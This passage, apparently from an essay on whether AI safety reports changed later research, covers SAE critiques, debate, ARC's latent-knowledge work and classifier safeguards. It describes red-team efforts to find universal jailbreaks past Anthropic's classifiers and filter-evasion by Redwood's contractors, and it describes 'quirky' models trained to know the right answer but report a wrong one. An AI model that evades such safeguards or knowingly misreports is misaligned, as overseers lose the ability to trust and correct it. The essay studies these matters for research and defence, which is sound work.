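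Timing is much of the reason it is hard to tell whether a report changed other researchers' work. Nanda described the background to Google DeepMind's March 2025 report on SAEs in a conversation with Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, *White-box Methods for AI Control*. He said he had become less certain about SAEs "along with a decent chunk of the field", and that outside groups had been trying them on other tasks at the same time, with mixed results. Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists the report as one of five critiques of SAEs. Two of the others had come out in January 2025. One showed that SAEs can look interpretable even when trained on a network with random weights, and the other that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A researcher who gave up on SAEs in April 2025 could have done so for any of these reasons.

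A decision can also come before the report that explains it. Ought had stopped its experiments before it published them, and Google DeepMind's post announced a choice the team had already made. Collaborators and people at the same conferences may hear about such a choice months before the report and act on it, so comparing the field before and after the publication date could miss part of the effect.

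Citations are limited evidence of whether a report changed other researchers' work. A researcher can cite a report in a list of related work without having learned anything from it, or follow its advice but cite a peer-reviewed paper instead, because that looks better in a bibliography than a forum post.

### Later work on debate, latent knowledge and factual recall

Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated argument has had the clearest effect on later research. Arb Research lists twelve publications under its heading for work that uses existing models to help align others, and five have "debate" in their titles. *Prover-Estimator Debate* applies the lesson directly, with rules meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. But one of its two authors is Irving, who had helped to propose debate, so this is a small research community continuing its own work, and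 only weak evidence that a written report reached researchers outside it.

Other papers on the list test whether debate helps people judge controversial claims, or helps a weak model supervise a stronger one. Good results would not contradict the 2020 report, because Barnes and Christiano did not claim that debate fails on every question. Ordinary disputes may contain no obfuscated arguments, since nobody in them is able, or trying, to construct one. These papers show that the report did not stop researchers from studying debate, but they give little evidence of whether those researchers learned from it.

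ARC's influence appears in a paper on the same list about "quirky" language models. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced these models in 2023, in an earlier paper with "eliciting latent knowledge" in its title. They trained the models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Such a model still has the information needed to answer correctly but reports something else, so it is a small, real version of the predictor guarding the diamond. In the later paper, Belrose and two colleagues try to detect the wrong answers from unusual internal activity, which is close to the alarm that ARC began working towards after its contest.

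These researchers took up ARC's problem and its later approach, but it is much less clear that they used the contest's catalogue of failed proposals. The catalogue would mostly help researchers drop ideas that already have a known counterexample, such as a continuity penalty, and people rarely publish ideas they dropped for that reason.

The best sign that others have reused Google DeepMind's study of factual recall is a software library that offers the team's sports circuit for others to reproduce. The influence of the team's advice is harder to trace. The team recommended linear probes, but researchers had already used them for years, so a later paper that relies on one may not have been influenced by the project. MIRI's notice gave other researchers no method to copy or avoid. The accounts from Coordinal and the five-week programme date from 2026, and too few comparable projects have run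 since to show whether anyone planned differently because of them.

### Whether SAE research shrank

SAEs allow a better test, because many groups were working on them when Google DeepMind's report appeared. Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, believes the report mattered. In *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a song about interpretability that he posted in June 2026, he writes that from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025 people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing, and most negative evaluations carried little weight. He says that attitudes shifted only when "influential insiders to the SAE movement" became critical, and that they shifted so abruptly that the change was irrational. He compares it to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are good only for cutting curves.

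If Potts is right, Google DeepMind's report changed minds partly because of who wrote it. He has a stake in this account, since he worked on AxBench, a benchmark from early 2025 on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at steering a model, and he thinks the field paid too little attention to such results. He also offers a rival explanation, which is that Anthropic seemed to him to drop SAEs in the same month in favour of transcoders and related methods. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had done much to make SAEs popular. Because two leading laboratories moved at once, it is hard to tell which one other researchers followed.

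The volume of published work has not collapsed. In its entry *Sparse Coding*, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people worked full time on the approach, and listed 43 publications. It put the "pragmatic" interpretability that Google DeepMind now recommends at 30 to 60 people. These are rough guesses, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The two groups probably overlap.

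Nanda co-authored 12 of the 43 publications, more than anyone else. His team had deprioritised basic research on SAEs, but he also supervised outside researchers, and many of these projects had begun before the decision. A count for 2025 is therefore a poor test, because a paper that appeared that summer usually reflected a choice somebody had made the previous year.

ICLR 2026 is more informative, because its deadline fell in September 2025, about six months after the report. It accepted at least six papers with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in their titles, including one on building search systems, one on selecting training data and two on the conditions under which an SAE can recover the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of SAEs for language, some as recent as September 2026.

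SAE research therefore continued on a large scale, though it might have grown faster without the report. The big machine-learning conferences have been accepting more AI safety papers each year, so a steady number of SAE papers could still be a falling share of them. Arb Research's staff figure also has no comparable estimate for 2024.

Potts's impression of a decline and these counts can both be right. He was describing enthusiasm and the attention of the leading laboratories, which can both change within weeks. Publications also come from university groups with different interests. A team that wants to improve a search engine has little reason to stop working with SAEs because they were disappointing at detecting harmful requests.

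Google DeepMind had also made it cheap for other groups to continue working on SAEs by releasing Gemma Scope, a collection of them that anyone could download free, in 2024. Potts estimates that reproducing the collection would cost $210,000 to $350,000 at cloud prices, before the cost of running the model and storing its activations. The estimate is based on the developers' statement that they used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations, which would take around 175,000 hours on a processor that manages 10¹⁴ operations a second. The company's tools may have kept more people working on SAEs than its report drove away.

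That outcome would not have disappointed the team. Nanda told Clymer that he did not want the field to drop SAEs. He wanted fewer projects that assumed SAEs were useful and more that tried to find out what they were useful for. By that standard, how researchers tested SAEs after March 2025 matters more than how many researchers worked on them.

### Whether the tests changed

Some later studies address almost exactly the question Nanda hoped people would ask. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, one of the ICLR papers, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and checked whether the more interpretable ones were also better for steering. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they turned up a latent, for example one for cake, and had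 a language model judge whether the answers mentioned cake, still followed the user's instructions and read fluently. The overall score is a type of average that falls to zero if any part does, so a fluent answer about cake that ignores the instructions scores zero.

They then compared all 4,005 possible pairs of SAEs. The measure of agreement between interpretability and steering would be 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steered better, and about 0 if the two scores were unrelated. It was 0.298, which means that, ties aside, the more interpretable SAE steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. The link was strongest when few latents were active on each token, and it disappeared or slightly reversed when hundreds were.

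Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents are poorly suited to steering. They selected the latents that, when turned up, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Steering scores rose by about 52% over the best earlier selection method, but the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. This supports the Google DeepMind team's later regret about how it had measured SAEs. However, the researchers took their tests from AxBench and from SAEBench, which Nanda helped write, and their question follows naturally from those benchmarks. Their work is consistent with the report's lesson but doesn't show that they learned it from the report.

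*Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) is an open reply to AxBench, and its subtitle reverses the claim in the AxBench paper's title. It used labelled datasets to decide what each latent stands for, whereas earlier work had relied on a language model's description. SAEs steered much better than AxBench had reported, though still not quite as well as prompting the model. AxBench's negative result had a visible effect because it gave critics a specific score to improve on. Google DeepMind's post was harder to challenge because no single result had settled the company's decision.

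At least one paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cites the March report. The paper's subtitle is about whether SAEs beat random baselines. That question belongs to the same sceptical tradition as the report, but it follows more closely from the January 2025 work on random networks.

The study of 113 datasets by Kantamneni and colleagues had a clearer effect on later research. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, reported results on the same 113 tasks. For one version, a probe limited to one latent classified about 76% of examples correctly on average, and a probe with five latents about 81%. A year or two earlier, such a paper might have reported little more than reconstruction error.

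However, researchers can adopt the critics' test without addressing their criticism, because these scores can show that one SAE is better than another without showing that either beats an ordinary linear probe, which was the comparison Kantamneni and colleagues cared about.

Lamsiyah and colleagues repeat the criticism in their survey. They advise anyone who knows what they want to detect to start with a well-tuned supervised probe, trained on the same number of labelled examples. For steering, they advise first trying to add a pattern taken directly from the model's activations. They recommend SAEs mainly for discovery, for comparisons across many questions, or where SAEs have shown a particular advantage. Google DeepMind's team had reached similar conclusions, but Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues and another paper for the comparison with probes. The Kantamneni paper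 and the Google DeepMind post share authors, so Nanda's team may have had more influence through the paper than through the post.

The survey also shows that practice remained uneven. In one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a pattern computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone. A study of sentiment classification reported a gain of 37 points with one wording of the prompt and 3 points with another. Another group repaired wrong answers by adjusting latents towards the known correct answer, which shows that a repair is possible but not that a system could make it without being told the answer. The survey includes a table separating weak evidence from strong, which suggests that careful comparisons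 had not become routine by late 2026.

The report, or the wider evidence it was part of, may also have had an effect Nanda did not want. Potts complains that Google DeepMind's later post on pragmatic interpretability made many people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole. The post dropped one very ambitious goal after about four years, by his estimate, and he thinks that goal might reasonably take 40 or 400 years.

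### Redwood's remedies in later classifiers

Redwood's postmortem proposed three remedies, so its influence on other researchers can be tested more specifically. Companies now need very reliable text classifiers to keep their chatbots from helping people make weapons. Arb Research estimated that more than 100 people were working full time on such safeguards in 2025.

A prominent example is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2025). The classifiers check what users ask and what the chatbot writes. Language models generate most of the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content allowed and forbidden. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. An improved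 version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In a public demonstration in February 2025, a participant found a universal jailbreak.

Those 3,000 hours are not comparable with the 26 minutes that Redwood's contractors needed. A contractor had only to get one bad sentence past the filter, whereas Anthropic's attackers needed a method that worked on question after question. The design of the two projects is easier to compare:

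| Redwood's remedy | What Anthropic did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the most blatant failures | Rewarded attackers for strategies that drew detailed answers to many questions, but built most of the training data from written rules | Partial |
| Retrain after every small batch of attacks | Used automated attacks to produce more training data; in a separate project, *Rapid Response*, retrained a classifier after seeing a single example of each kind of attack | Close |
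| Choose a task that only a capable model could fail | Judged attacks by how detailed the forbidden answers were, which a weak model could not supply | Close |

In the last match, Redwood had come to wish it had counted only vivid injuries, and Anthropic compared the answers attackers obtained with those of an unguarded model, so a vague or mistaken answer about a weapon did not count as a full success. But Anthropic did not follow every suggestion, since it kept separate classifiers as filters.

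This resemblance is weak evidence that anyone learned from the postmortem. A company defending a real product has its own reasons to worry more about detailed instructions than vague hints, and to respond quickly to new attacks. Anthropic presented the classifiers as a defense against jailbreaks, which were already a familiar problem. A citation of Redwood's 2022 paper would not be strong evidence either, because Redwood set out the three remedies later, in the postmortem.

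Researchers may also have taken the lessons with them to new projects. Daniel Ziegler, who led the injury project, co-wrote a 2025 Anthropic paper on finding models' hidden goals, which Arb Research lists in its entry on *Pragmatic interpretability*. Someone who has watched contractors write borderline injuries for months can warn new colleagues about it without citing a forum post. In a field this small, former staff may pass on more lessons than documents do, but outsiders can see only the documents.

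### What studies of debriefs can add

Researchers outside AI have measured whether people improve after reviewing their own work. Armies, hospitals and airlines use structured debriefs, in which the people involved in an exercise or operation meet soon afterwards to discuss what happened and what to do differently. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations compared with a control group. This means a typical person or team that had a debrief would do better than about 75% of those that had not. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulations and real settings.

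Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) found a somewhat larger average effect, 0.79 standard deviations, in 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. With an effect of that size, a typical participant would do better than about 79% of a control group. The two analyses probably include many of the same experiments, so the second is only partly independent evidence. Still, the effect is large for something that takes as little effort as a conversation.

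These findings support the first kind of effect, in which a team learns from its own project, but they are much weaker support for publishing. Participants in a debrief were present at the event, can correct one another's memories and can ask what a colleague meant. They usually face a similar task soon afterwards, which also lets researchers measure the improvement. A stranger reading Redwood's postmortem has none of these advantages and has to notice that, for example, a plan to pay people for fooling a spam filter has the same weakness as a plan to pay them for hiding injuries in fan fiction.

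Researchers also don't have to read a forum post, whereas an officer can order a platoon to attend a debrief. The researchers most confident in a plan may be the least likely to look for accounts of similar plans that failed. Forum comments are the closest thing outsiders have to a debrief, because readers can question the people who were involved, as Habryka did with Redwood.

Training programmes such as MATS could test the effect of written reports directly, because they start many small research projects at about the same time. An organiser could give a relevant postmortem to a random half of the teams before they write their plans, then ask reviewers who don't know which teams received it to check the plans for the mistake it describes. The groups would be small, and some participants would already have read the postmortem. But the comparison would separate the effect of the report from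 the effect of everything else the field learned that year, which citations cannot do.
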